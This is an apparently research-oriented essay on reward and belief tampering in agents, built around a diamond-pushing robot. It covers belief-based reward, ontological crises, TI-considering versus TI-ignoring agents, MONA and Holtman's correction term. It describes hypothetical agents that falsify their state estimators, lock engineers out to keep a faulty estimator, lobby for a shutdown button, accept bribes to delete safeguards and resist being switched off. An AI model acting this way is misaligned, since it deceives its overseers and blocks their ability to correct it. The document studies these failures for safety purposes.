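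The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013) argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that inaccurate models lead to failures much simpler than self-delusion, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. This is fair for gross errors, but a model could be accurate about nearly everything and still mistake one kind of fake diamond for a real one. The agent would then earn reward for making fakes, without any other sign of trouble.

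### Fake diamonds in a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's proposal as *belief-based reward*, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input. The agent uses observations only to keep that belief connected to the world. Their gridworld with fake diamonds shows how this changes the agent's best plan.

The agent sees only four tiles, and each visit to a certain square covers one of them with a fake diamond that moves with the agent. A second square does the same with fake rocks. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear. The agent can push the only real diamond into the goal area by taking one step up and one step to the right.

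An observation-based reward counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The grid contains only one real diamond, which can add at most 1 to the count. But if the agent visits the fake-diamond square four times and then walks to the goal area, every tile it sees appears to hold a diamond, so the count can reach 4. In a long episode, the higher reward soon makes up for the extra walking, so the agent's best plan is to learn the way to the goal area, fill its view with fakes, go there, and stay.

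A belief-based reward is given for the number of real diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area. The agent's view is clear at the start, so it knows where the diamond is. If its model includes what the special square does, visiting that square four times doesn't change its belief about the real diamond, and the reward stays at zero. The agent does best to go up, then right, and stop, and fake diamonds would only obscure its view.

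The same result holds for the noisy camera from the first section. If a push works 80% of the time and the camera is right 90% of the time, the camera reads "diamond" after a push with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With a picture over the lens, it always reads "diamond". If the reward is 1 for each "diamond" reading, the robot therefore earns more from the picture, which gives 1, than from the push, which gives 0.74 on average. If the reward is the robot's belief that the diamond is inside, the push earns 0.8 on average and the picture earns nothing, because the robot knows that the picture caused the reading.

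These comparisons assume that the belief state tracks real diamonds, which a learned model will do only if tracking them improves its performance in training. In the gridworld, it does improve the performance of a model trained to predict future observations, because the agent can clear its view at any time, and what it sees then depends on where the real diamond is. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, later observations would not depend on the real diamond, and a model trained only on prediction could stop tracking it without predicting any worse.

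### What the reward function has to read

A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes. If nothing in the robot's history shows whether the diamond has reached the goal area, its belief won't either, and the reward function can't reward success. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, so that the agent has a reason to collect the evidence.

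In the camera example, if the reward equals the belief, the robot's average reward after the push is 0.8 whether or not it takes a reading, because the possible increases and decreases in belief cancel out on average. A robot with nothing left to decide would therefore have no reason to look. If the reward is instead 1 when the belief is above 0.95 and 0 otherwise, the robot receives no reward until it takes a reading. With probability 0.74 the reading is "diamond", which raises the belief to about 0.97 and gives the robot a reward of 1.

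The reward function must also determine from the belief state whether the task is done. This is easy if the belief is a table of probabilities that the designer laid out, but much harder if it is the internal state of a neural network. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists six roles that the hidden state of a learned world model can play, including belief state, memory, and a space for planning. Each role determines what the hidden state keeps and discards, so a network built for a role other than belief state may not hold the belief that the reward function needs.

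If the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent may earn reward by getting into those states. Everitt and colleagues describe an especially difficult case. A good model of the gridworld represents both the real diamonds and the fakes on the lens, since it needs both to predict what the agent will see. The reward function has to find the part of the network that represents real diamonds, but the network may not clearly separate these from the fakes.

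*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training an agent to report its beliefs and rewarding it according to the report can fail even with perfect feedback. The paper defines an honest agent as one that always gives the answer it considers most probable. Trainers can score answers only on the basis of what they can observe themselves, so if the evaluator is always right during training, an honest agent can earn the same score as one that gives the answer the evaluator would accept. The two agents answer differently in any later situation where the evaluator would be wrong, and a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every fully capable agent then gives the evaluator's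 answer.

Anyone who trains a program to read the diamond robot's beliefs faces a similar ambiguity. If all the training examples were collected while the camera worked, "there is a diamond in the goal area" and "the camera shows a diamond" are true in nearly the same cases. A program that learns to read the second belief will look correct until the robot covers the lens.

The theorem by Friedl and colleagues applies to training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the network's internals. Balcells and colleagues provide an encouraging example with their linear readouts from language models, but they had built the random processes themselves and could compare each readout with the correct probabilities. The same comparison is not possible for a robot in an ordinary building, because nobody has a list of the correct beliefs.

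### When the representation changes

A reward function that reads beliefs correctly may stop doing so when the estimator changes. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one estimator represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining replaces the first estimator with the second but leaves the reward function unchanged, the agent will earn reward for the opposite of its task, even though nothing in the world has changed and nobody has tampered with anything.

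A new estimator may also represent the world in terms of different objects. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term *ontological crisis* for the case where an agent has replaced its model of the world and its goal refers to things that the new model may not contain. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer obvious how to evaluate any state of the world.

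Defining the goal in terms of percepts avoids this problem, because the set of possible percepts stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because the reward signal is only a stand-in for changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate the system that produces it. So the designer has to choose between an input with a stable meaning that the agent can forge and one that is harder to forge but may change in meaning.

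De Blanc's own remedy is to translate between the agent's old and new models. Suppose the designer defined the utility U on the states of the old model, and the agent now uses the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of U under that distribution. To find φ, he searches for a pair of maps, φ and one in the other direction, that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe.

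He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best map from ten runs of a simple search, each end maps to the same end of the old corridor. The second cell maps to the old second cell, the fourth maps to the old third, and the middle cell is split almost evenly between those two old cells (0.503 and 0.496). The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

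De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is far from a general solution. It requires both models to have finitely many states and to share sensors and actions. It becomes computationally intractable for large models, and even in the corridor the search found several local optima.

The later paper *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines which concepts are certain to survive a change of model. It considers two learners that make the same predictions about a set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each learner's variable must account for everything that two parts of the observations have in common, so that the parts are independent once the variable is known. The paper proves that one learner can be sure its variable is a function of the other's, whatever variable the other uses, exactly when each part of the observations is enough by itself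 to determine that learner's variable.

The condition is necessary because the other learner might use one part of the observations as its hidden variable, so the concept has to be recoverable from that part alone. It is sufficient because anything recoverable from both parts is information they share, and the other learner's variable has to contain all the information they share. A weaker version of the result holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

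Temperature is one of their examples, because widely separated pieces of a gas in equilibrium all have the same temperature and are otherwise independent. This suggests that de Blanc's agent would have less trouble if its goal referred to temperature rather than the movement of atoms. However, such variables do not always exist, and the guarantee applies only where the old and new models make the same predictions.

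It also doesn't distinguish a diamond from a convincing picture of one. If the robot's camera makes independent errors and nobody moves the diamond, a hundred readings from the morning and a hundred from the afternoon will each be enough to determine where the diamond is, so its position comes close to meeting the condition. But if there is a diamond-shaped smudge on the lens, the morning and afternoon readings will both show the smudge. The concept sure to carry over to the next model is then what the camera shows, which is not what the designer cares about.

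### The estimator becomes the target

Belief-based reward removes the gain from putting a picture over the lens by making the reward depend on a number in the robot's memory, but the robot could now try to change that number. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.1 in its model of the camera would soon earn it a reward close to 1 at every step, even with the goal area empty. Pushing the diamond brings only 0.8 on average before the robot looks. Everitt and colleagues compare this worry to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would let people believe their world was perfect.

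The arguments for belief-based reward do not address this objection, because they take the estimator as given, as Kaelbling and colleagues did. Hibbard proves that the kind of agent he proposes would not choose to rewrite its own utility function, but he assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. In his two toy worlds, the switch changes what the agent observes but not the procedure that interprets the observations.

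The robot's need for accurate information may not protect the estimator either. If the robot steers by the same belief that determines its reward, corrupting that belief will make it steer badly, just as covering a shared camera would. But if the reward is computed from a separate copy of the belief, the robot could falsify the copy and keep steering by the original. Whether it would expect to gain from tampering depends on which estimator it uses to judge the plan, since its present estimator still predicts an empty goal area.

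## Why an agent that plans with its present estimator gains nothing by changing it

Suppose the diamond robot can take one more action before it receives its reward, which is the probability its belief state assigns to the diamond being in the goal area. The robot knows the diamond is outside. It can push the diamond, which moves it inside 80% of the time, or install a new state estimator that reports success whatever the camera shows. Its choice depends on which belief state it uses to score each plan.

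The robot might forecast the number its memory will contain afterwards. That number averages 0.8 after a push but is always 1 after the edit, so the robot tampers.

Alternatively, the robot might forecast the events each action would cause and use its *present* estimator to calculate the probability that the diamond is inside. The push still scores 0.8. The edit leaves the diamond outside and scores 0, because the present estimator evaluates a history in which the robot changed its software and pushed nothing, so the robot chooses the push.

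Both versions of the robot have the same information. Each predicts that the edit would put a 1 in memory and leave the goal area empty. They differ only in what they maximize:

Scoring future reports: E[R(B_later)]

Scoring by the present estimator: E[R(B_now)]

B_later is the belief state the robot's future estimator will produce. B_now is the belief state the present estimator would produce from the same actions and observations. The reward function R is the same for both.

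### The premises

The robot chooses before the edit takes effect, so it must use its present estimator to choose. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about reward functions. An agent might benefit from changing the function it is using to choose an action, but the action can't change that function in time, because the choice comes first.

Forecasting with the present estimator is not enough to prevent tampering. A robot that scores future reports does this too, and so can predict that the edit would put a 1 in memory. The designer must also have the reward function score the present estimator's beliefs. The planner therefore generates possible sequences of actions and observations, runs the present estimator on each, and passes the resulting belief states to the reward function. It compares policies by their expected total reward and takes the first action of the best one.

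The robot also has to predict the effects of the edit correctly. If its model wrongly predicted that the new software would move the diamond, the robot would install it. Planning programs often find plans that score well only because the model mispredicts their results. The 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper treats this as a separate problem, in which the part of the agent that searches for plans exploits errors in the part that predicts their results. The claim that an agent gains nothing by tampering is about the two parts together. The paper also suggests that this problem may be less dangerous than other failures, because it usually makes the agent ineffective, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward may remain capable while it pursues the wrong goal.

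Finally, the argument assumes that the reward function is fixed and the estimator is private.

Given these premises, an edit can change the robot's score only by changing what the robot does later. But the robot's present plan already covers those later actions, and its present estimator scores no other plan higher, so an edit cannot raise the score. A robot with limited computing power is a partial exception, since faster software might find a better plan that its present software would miss. That could give it a reason to upgrade, but not to install an estimator that always reports success.

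### Judging the future by a present standard

Researchers first applied this idea to reward functions. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007), a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. That code includes its reward function, so the program might replace the function with one that always returns the maximum. To prevent this, Schmidhuber had the program evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function.

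Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. Let t be the present step, k a future step, and Θ_k the setting of the reward function at step k. A standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_k; Θ_k), which scores each future state with the setting in force at that step. A current-reward-function agent uses the present setting for every future state, so it maximizes the sum of R(S_k; Θ_t).

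In one version of their gridworld, the agent can walk onto a square that changes the reward for each rock in the goal area from −1 to +1. If it does this and then brings in one diamond and two rocks, the new reward function gives it 3 per step. The current function scores the same outcome at 1 − 2 = −1 per step. An agent that plans with the current function therefore gains nothing by stepping on the square and brings in only the diamond.

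If a designer instead had the agent judge the future by the reward function it started with, the agent would have to look that function up in memory, so in effect it would be optimizing its current memory of the original. An agent told to use its original estimator would have the same problem.

Daniel Dewey (2011) applied a similar idea to agents that are still learning what to value. As the online discussion *value learners and wireheading* explains, Dewey's agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from the history of its interactions. It scores an action a by considering each history h that might follow:

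Σ_h P(h|a) Σ_U P(U|h) U(h)

P(U|h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. Suppose the robot does not know whether its owner wants diamonds or rocks in the goal area. In a predicted future where the owner asks for diamonds, P(U|h) is higher for the diamond function, so the robot scores that future mainly by its diamonds. The rule that gives P(U|h) is a mathematical function of the history, not a physical process in the robot's memory. Overwriting the probabilities stored there would not change what the rule returns, so the robot can't raise its score that way. It might still gain by influencing what the owner says.

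### The 2016 theorems

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves the consequences of three ways of scoring self-modification. In its model, each action combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make essentially any modification at any time. Real agents have less freedom, but if an agent with this much freedom has no reason to harm itself, neither does a less capable one.

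The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes it will keep following its present policy. The *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but recognizes that any policy it installs will determine its later actions.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that resets its utility function to always return 1. If each step of delay reduces the value of utility by 10%, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The command guarantees this total, so entering it is optimal for a hedonistic agent. After that, the agent has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving high utility, and it could be hard to switch off.

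The ignorant agent gives the same value to entering the command and leaving it alone, because it expects to keep playing good chess either way. It could therefore destroy its own ability to play without expecting any loss. The realistic agent foresees that entering the command would leave its later self with no reason to win. It evaluates that outcome with its present utility function, which assigns value to wins, so it does not enter the command.

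The theorem about realistic agents states that, at every step, the policy then in use picks an action as good as the one the original policy would have picked, judged by the original utility function. The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy at step t chooses optimally, including when it chooses the next policy. If that next policy would act suboptimally after even one possible percept, choosing it would give the agent lower expected utility than keeping the original policy, because the model gives every percept some probability. That contradicts the assumption, so the next policy must also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the one after it.

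Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. That guarantee is weaker because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies under which they damage themselves. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent. It allows harmless modifications, such as faster code that makes the same choices, so the designer doesn't need a self-modification penalty meant to separate good changes from bad ones. But it covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its policies, and it does not prevent the agent from altering the chess program to report false wins.

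The theorem does not directly cover changes to the estimator. Everitt and colleagues (2016) assume that the agent's model of the world is fixed and that its predictions do not depend on past self-modifications, which they describe as mainly a technical assumption. A faulty estimator can still be represented in their model as a faulty policy, since a robot that takes every reading as proof of a diamond responds to its history differently from a normal one. The realistic agent would avoid installing such a policy. However, the model cannot represent a reward that depends on the belief state, because its utility functions take the history as input. With such a reward, changing the estimator can affect both the robot's choices and the score that a given history receives.

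### The same belief in two codes

One estimator can represent a belief as (0.9, 0.1) while an equally accurate one represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), because training rewards correct forecasts and does not determine which number inside the model represents which state of the world. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, together with all their connections, leaves its forecasts unchanged. Two training runs that start from different random weights may therefore end up with opposite arrangements.

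Suppose the robot's original estimator lists the probability of "diamond inside" first, a new one lists it second, and the reward function returns whichever number comes first. With the original estimator, pushing the diamond gives an average belief state of (0.8, 0.2) and a reward of 0.8. Leaving it outside gives (0, 1) and a reward of 0, so the robot pushes. With the new estimator, pushing gives (0.2, 0.8) and a reward of 0.2, while leaving the diamond outside gives (1, 0) and a reward of 1. The robot now leaves the diamond outside, and if it found the diamond inside, it would get more reward by pushing it out, even though it has no false beliefs about where the diamond is.

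This reversal is an example of time-inconsistency. If, when installing the new estimator, the engineers also changed the reward function to return the second number, the robot would keep pushing diamonds into the goal area.

### What the agent expects its later self to do

An agent that scores the future by its present estimator must also predict its own later actions. A TI-considering agent predicts that it will choose them using whatever estimator it has at the time, while a TI-ignoring agent predicts them as if it would keep its present one. Everitt and Hutter made the same distinction in 2018 with two hypothetical interventions: setting the agent's policy to π now and allowing later changes to it, or setting the policy to π now and at every later step.

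A TI-considering agent plans backwards from the last step. For each situation it might be in by then, including each estimator it might have, it works out what its later self would choose. It then moves back one step and repeats the calculation, taking those choices as given. A TI-ignoring agent instead picks the policy that would score best if it followed that policy throughout.

To compare the agents' choices, suppose the diamond robot has two steps, a camera that never makes mistakes, and a single reward after the second step. If the first push fails, the robot can push again, so its chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. It can also install the estimator that always reports success, either during the first push with no penalty or instead of pushing. Afterwards it will believe the diamond is inside, so it will not push at the second step. The table gives the reward each agent expects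 from each first action, and the actual probability that the diamond ends up inside.

| First action | Agent that scores future reports | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Push and install | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Install only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The agent that scores future reports prefers either kind of tampering to honest work. The TI-considering agent forecasts the chances correctly and prefers to keep its estimator. If someone else were about to install the new estimator during the first push, this agent would give up as much as 0.16 of its reward to prevent it. The TI-ignoring agent values the first two rows equally, because it expects to push again after a failure even if the installed estimator would stop it from noticing the failure. It avoids the third row only because installing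 the estimator takes a step that it could have used to push.

Causal influence diagrams give the same result without the numbers. In the TI-considering agent's diagram, the later self is a separate decision-maker, and the following path runs from the first action to the reward:

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3

The first action A_1 can affect Θ_2, the estimator in use at step 2. The later self uses Θ_2 to choose A_2, which affects the world and therefore the belief B_3 and the reward R_3, both calculated from the estimator that the robot had at step 1. The path rule therefore permits an instrumental goal to influence Θ_2. The exception for variables that affect reward only through the agent's own later actions does not apply, because A_2 counts as somebody else's action. This is Claim 8 of the 2021 paper: if the reward function is fixed and the estimator is private, a TI-considering agent with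 belief-based rewards *may* have an instrumental goal to preserve its estimator.

The word "may" is needed because a path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, the agent gains nothing by preserving the estimator if the task needs no action after the first step. The agent might instead protect its objective by letting the estimator change and adjusting its later self's reward function to match, but it would then have to consider future changes to its reward function as well. A designer can make an agent TI-considering about one component and TI-ignoring about the other.

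In the TI-ignoring agent's diagram, A_2 is the agent's own action, and the agent assumes that it will choose A_2 using its *present* estimator and the belief that estimator would compute. A link from Θ_2 to A_2 could remain, because a changed estimator can be evidence about the world. If the robot finds new software in its memory, it may infer that an engineer has visited the room and perhaps moved the diamond. Everitt and colleagues remove this link by having the agent assume that its later selves will not use their estimators as evidence. Then no path leads from Θ_2 to any reward that the present agent is optimizing, so under the same two conditions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future estimator (Claim 9).

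An agent that learns from experience may end up with one of these designs without anyone choosing it. The algorithm SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so it can learn that an edit leads to bad choices later. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next. The 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper suggests that SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning TI-ignoring, and warns that an agent intended to be TI-ignoring might accidentally learn to be TI-considering.

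### From one claim in 2019 to two in 2021

The 2019 version reached a broader conclusion in Claim 11, that all the agents considered in the paper lack an incentive for belief tampering. Claim 12 added that agents with belief-based rewards, which that version called "model-based rewards", lack an incentive to tamper with the inputs to their reward function. The reason was again that the agents choose actions using their current beliefs about future states, and an action can falsify only their future beliefs.

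To support this with a causal influence diagram, the 2019 version had to represent beliefs that the agent could influence. A causal influence diagram already describes what the agent believes about its environment, so a full representation would have had to contain itself. The paper instead used a memory node, I_2, as a stand-in for belief. I_2 normally records the agent's past observations, actions and rewards, but the first action can alter it, for instance by erasing an inconvenient fact. I_2 affects the final reward only through the agent's second action, so the agent's only reason to influence its memory is to make it more informative.

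In the two-step example, suppose that the robot erases the result of its first push, and that pushing a diamond that is already inside knocks it out 80% of the time. The robot then has to choose its second action without knowing whether the first push worked. Its best choice is to stop, which gives a 0.8 chance of success instead of the 0.96 it would have if it kept the result. If it always pushed again, the chance would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Erasing the result therefore lowers the robot's best chance of success by 0.16.

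The 2019 version acknowledged that the memory node covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all, and the node does not cover the estimator that always reports success. The record of the failed push can be complete and correct, yet the edited robot draws the wrong conclusion from it and does not push again. The 2019 diagram misses this because it treats the second action as the first robot's choice, when a robot with a different estimator makes that choice.

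The 2021 version gives the estimator its own node and separates the belief states that different estimators would compute from the same events. It also distinguishes agents that plan for a changed later self from those that don't. With these changes, the single claim about all agents became Claims 8 and 9, with a fixed reward function and a private estimator as explicit conditions. Claims 11 and 12 had not stated these conditions.

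The main argument from 2019 still holds, since neither of the 2021 designs gives the robot a reason to make itself believe it has succeeded when it has not. But it no longer follows that every such agent is indifferent to its estimator. The 2021 diagrams also have no separate node for stored memory, so they represent changes to the estimator more directly than edits to the memory it uses.

### What each design costs

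An agent that preserves its estimator may also preserve the estimator's mistakes. Suppose the robot's estimator cannot tell glass from diamond, only a lump of glass is within reach, and engineers plan to install a corrected version after the robot's first step. The uncorrected robot would push the glass into the goal area at the second step and expects a reward of 0.8. The corrected robot would ignore the glass. Since the present estimator classifies the glass as a diamond, it assigns this behavior a reward of 0. If a TI-considering robot can lock the engineers out at the first step, it expects to gain 0.8 by doing so. A TI-ignoring robot expects 0.8 whether or not it locks them out, so it has no reason to stop them.

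The preserving robot would still accept an update that, by its present estimator, leads to the same actions or better ones. But engineers most need to correct an estimator when it misjudges the correction. Everitt and colleagues (2016) identify the same weakness in realistic agents, which resist changes to a badly specified utility function. They add that such an agent may modify itself to stop exploring, since exploring usually lowers expected utility by its current model. A robot that stops exploring may never collect the evidence that would reveal an error in its model.

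An indifferent agent accepts corrections but does not protect its estimator. If the shortest route to the diamond passes a magnet that would erase the estimator, a TI-ignoring robot takes that route to save time, because it expects to behave normally afterwards. This is the risk of accidental self-damage that the 2016 paper found in ignorant agents.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more cooperative agent would tolerate changes to its objective, maintain the user's ability to make them (for example, by repairing a broken communication channel), and avoid steps the user might later want to reverse. A TI-ignoring agent does the first but may not do the other two. In their example, an agent can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop, and it can predict that its user wants only a million diamonds. The user will be able to change the agent's reward function after the millionth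 diamond, but the process will keep running. The agent has no reason to avoid starting the process, because its present reward function values every diamond.

An agent that protects itself but still accepts correction would have to distinguish its user's changes from accidents and attacks. Without a reliable way to do this, the indifferent design seems safer wherever people can watch the robot and restore its software from backups. They can repair damage that an indifferent robot fails to prevent, but a robot that guards a faulty estimator would resist their repairs. Indifference is riskier in a machine that nobody can reach, such as a rover on another planet, where an unnoticed accident could end the mission.

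### Optimizing one step at a time

Besides scoring futures by the present estimator, a designer can remove the gain from an edit by stopping later rewards from influencing the agent's choice. This works because an edit increases reward only after it takes effect. MONA, the training method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, does this by replacing later rewards with an overseer's forecast.

The theorem that a MONA agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward follows from the path rule. Paths run from action a_i through its immediate result, s_i, to the two parts of the reward for that step, so the agent does have a control incentive on those. But a_i is not chosen to optimize later rewards, and no path leads from them or from later states to anything it is chosen to optimize.

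Consider the single choice between pushing and installing an edited estimator again, but with the reward arriving one step later and based on whatever belief the installed estimator reports. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the push is worth 0.8 and the edit 1.0, so training favours the edit. Under MONA, the immediate reward is 0 in both cases. An overseer who expects the push to work 80% of the time and sees no use in the edit might give approvals of 0.8 and 0. The robot then learns to push, even though the false report would still have earned a reward. MONA therefore does not need a planner that runs the present estimator on imagined futures, so it can be used for agents without an explicit model of the world.

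This holds only if the edit takes effect after the agent has received its reward for that step. If the robot could edit its estimator and have the new version compute the reward within the same step, the altered belief would be part of the immediate result, which the robot has an incentive to control. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. In a variant that optimizes over several steps at once, the agent again has an incentive to edit its estimator if the edit would increase its reward within those steps.

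The approval must also be based on a forecast of the right quantity. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer who relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, may approve a trick that the traders foresaw but the overseer did not. In the robot's case, traders who bet on the recorded reward would correctly forecast 1.0 for the edit and 0.8 for the push. Traders who bet on whether a person will find a diamond in the goal area would forecast 0 for the edit and 0.8 for the push.

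Another of their theorems states that MONA is optimal if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. When the agent can corrupt the reward, the best policy by this measure includes the corruption. Approval defined this way would give the edit a score of 1.0, and the robot would tamper again.

An agent trained with MONA will not discover a good long-term strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered easier to detect and less harmful. MONA also gives the agent no reason to protect its future estimator unless the overseer recognizes the value of protecting it and approves of actions that do so. Nor does it rule out accidental tampering. If an action looks useful in itself but damages the estimator, and the overseer does not notice the damage,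 the agent will still learn to take it.

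## The assumptions behind the no-incentive results

Claims 8 and 9 apply to diagrams that omit certain arrows. For the claims to apply to a real machine, its designer has to ensure that it lacks the dependencies those arrows would represent. The claims also rely on conditions that arrows cannot represent, such as whether training produces the agent in the diagram.

### Nobody else reads the estimator

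An estimator is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Assuming privacy removes the diagram's arrow from Θ_2, the estimator in use at step 2, to S_3, the next state of the world. With the arrow, a path runs from the robot's first action through Θ_2 and S_3 to the reward. Scoring plans with the present estimator doesn't block this path, because the change to S_3 is a real change in the world.

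Suppose the diamond robot earns 1 for each diamond it believes is in the goal area, its camera never makes mistakes, and its push succeeds 80% of the time. After the push, a delivery machine reads the robot's belief and brings one spare diamond if the robot believes the push failed. With an accurate estimator, the robot can expect 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 diamond. If it installs an estimator that always reports failure during the push, the machine always comes, and the robot can expect 1.8. Tampering with its own beliefs to mislead the machine scores well under the robot's current estimator, because the extra diamonds will really be there.

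Everitt and colleagues mention a less artificial case from open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's programs. An agent there may need to change its own reward function to make a good contract, since the other player can check its code before agreeing.

An outsider can also pay for the change directly. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which each petrol car costs it 2. Left alone, the agent diverts some of its capacity into lobbying for a later press. To prevent this, Holtman adds a one-off correction to the reward at the moment of the press:

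correction = V_N − V_S

V_N is the reward the agent could have expected if the old reward function had stayed in place, and V_S is the reward that an agent with only the new reward function would expect from then on. The correction makes up for any expected reward lost through the button press and cancels any gained, so the agent no longer benefits from trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

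A visitor then offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its own reward function. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. It plans ahead with its current reward function and normally has a reason to preserve it, but six cars are worth more under that function than what the agent loses by deleting the correction.

### A detector that the agent builds itself

In these examples, someone else was already observing the agent's internals. Holtman found that an agent may itself build the observer. The proof that the correction works needs an assumption much like privacy, namely that the physics of the factory does not depend on which reward function the agent contains. Holtman could not complete the proof without this assumption, and so asked whether the agent could make it false.

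The agent can build a detector that inspects its reward function and halts electric car production if it finds only the new rules installed. The actual agent never triggers the detector, because its reward function contains the old rules, the new rules and the correction. But the agent calculates V_S by imagining a version of itself that has only the new rules, and in that imagined factory the detector stops production.

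Suppose five steps remain after the press, the agent can make 10 electric cars per step, and later rewards count in full. Without the detector, the agent earns 50 after the press and V_S is 50, so the two cancel. With the detector, the agent still earns 50, but V_S falls to 0. The agent has gained 50 by sabotaging a factory that exists only in its calculations, so it now has an incentive to get the button pressed. In one of Holtman's simulation runs, the agent makes petrol cars for two steps, builds the mechanism, lobbies twice for an *earlier* press, and then makes electric cars as usual.

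So a designer who inspects the room and finds nothing reading the robot's memory has checked only that the arrow is missing today. A proof requires the arrow to stay missing in every situation the agent can bring about.

The plain designs in Claims 8 and 9 seem less vulnerable than Holtman's. If the diamond robot could build a detector that drops a diamond into the goal area when the estimator changes, it could build a machine that drops the diamond unconditionally, so it has no use for the detector. Holtman's agent gained because its reward function compared the reward it actually received with that of an imagined agent with different internals. Designs that add such a comparison, for instance to make an agent indifferent to retraining, need more care. Holtman's later version of the correction has a proof that does not require blind physics, so this loophole can be closed.

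### The reward function stays fixed

Claims 8 and 9 also assume that the robot can't change the program that turns its beliefs into reward. If the robot scores the future with its current reward function, it gains nothing by rewriting that program, but an implementation can lose this protection without anyone noticing.

Many model-based agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, and plan with those predictions. This resembles planning with the present reward function, but the results can differ. If such an agent wanders onto the square that changes the reward for rocks and then collects some rocks, an accurate predictor will learn that stepping on the square leads to high reward. Planning with the present reward function would never lead to that conclusion. Everitt and colleagues therefore want the planner to query the function itself rather than a learned approximation.

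If the state estimator keeps learning, it may change how it represents the world, and a fixed reward function will then score its beliefs incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the reward function on human feedback as the agent works, so that it changes along with the estimator. The agent can then influence the reward function through that feedback. In one of their gridworlds, the agent can ask an expert, who says correctly whether diamonds and rocks are wanted, or a fool, who is happy with anything. A standard agent usually earns more reward by asking the fool and collecting everything.

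In a variant, the expert and the fool both chase the agent. An agent that considers how its later selves' objectives may differ runs from both, because either might alter its current reward function. Once one catches it, it runs only from the other. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to run from either or to seek out the expert, so someone has to make sure that it gets good feedback more often than bad.

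The reward must also depend on what the agent believes about the world and not on which estimator is installed. This rules out a direct arrow from the future estimator to the reward. A designer might add that arrow deliberately to penalize tampering. Holtman tests this by subtracting 10,000 from the factory agent's reward whenever its reward function changes. The agent then refuses the change for 5,004 petrol cars but accepts it for 5,006, as expected, since 5,000 petrol cars are worth 10,000.

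The agent weighs the fine against its other goals, which has side effects. If the fine is too high, the agent diverts resources to guarding against even very unlikely accidents, such as giant meteorites, and becomes easy to blackmail. If an attacker threatens to change the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars, the agent will comply even if the threat is barely credible.

### The estimator is not used as a notebook

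Claim 9 requires the agent to assume that its later selves will not treat their estimators as evidence about the world. This assumption removes the information link from Θ_2 to the second action, A_2. Without it, the agent may have a reason to write to its estimator.

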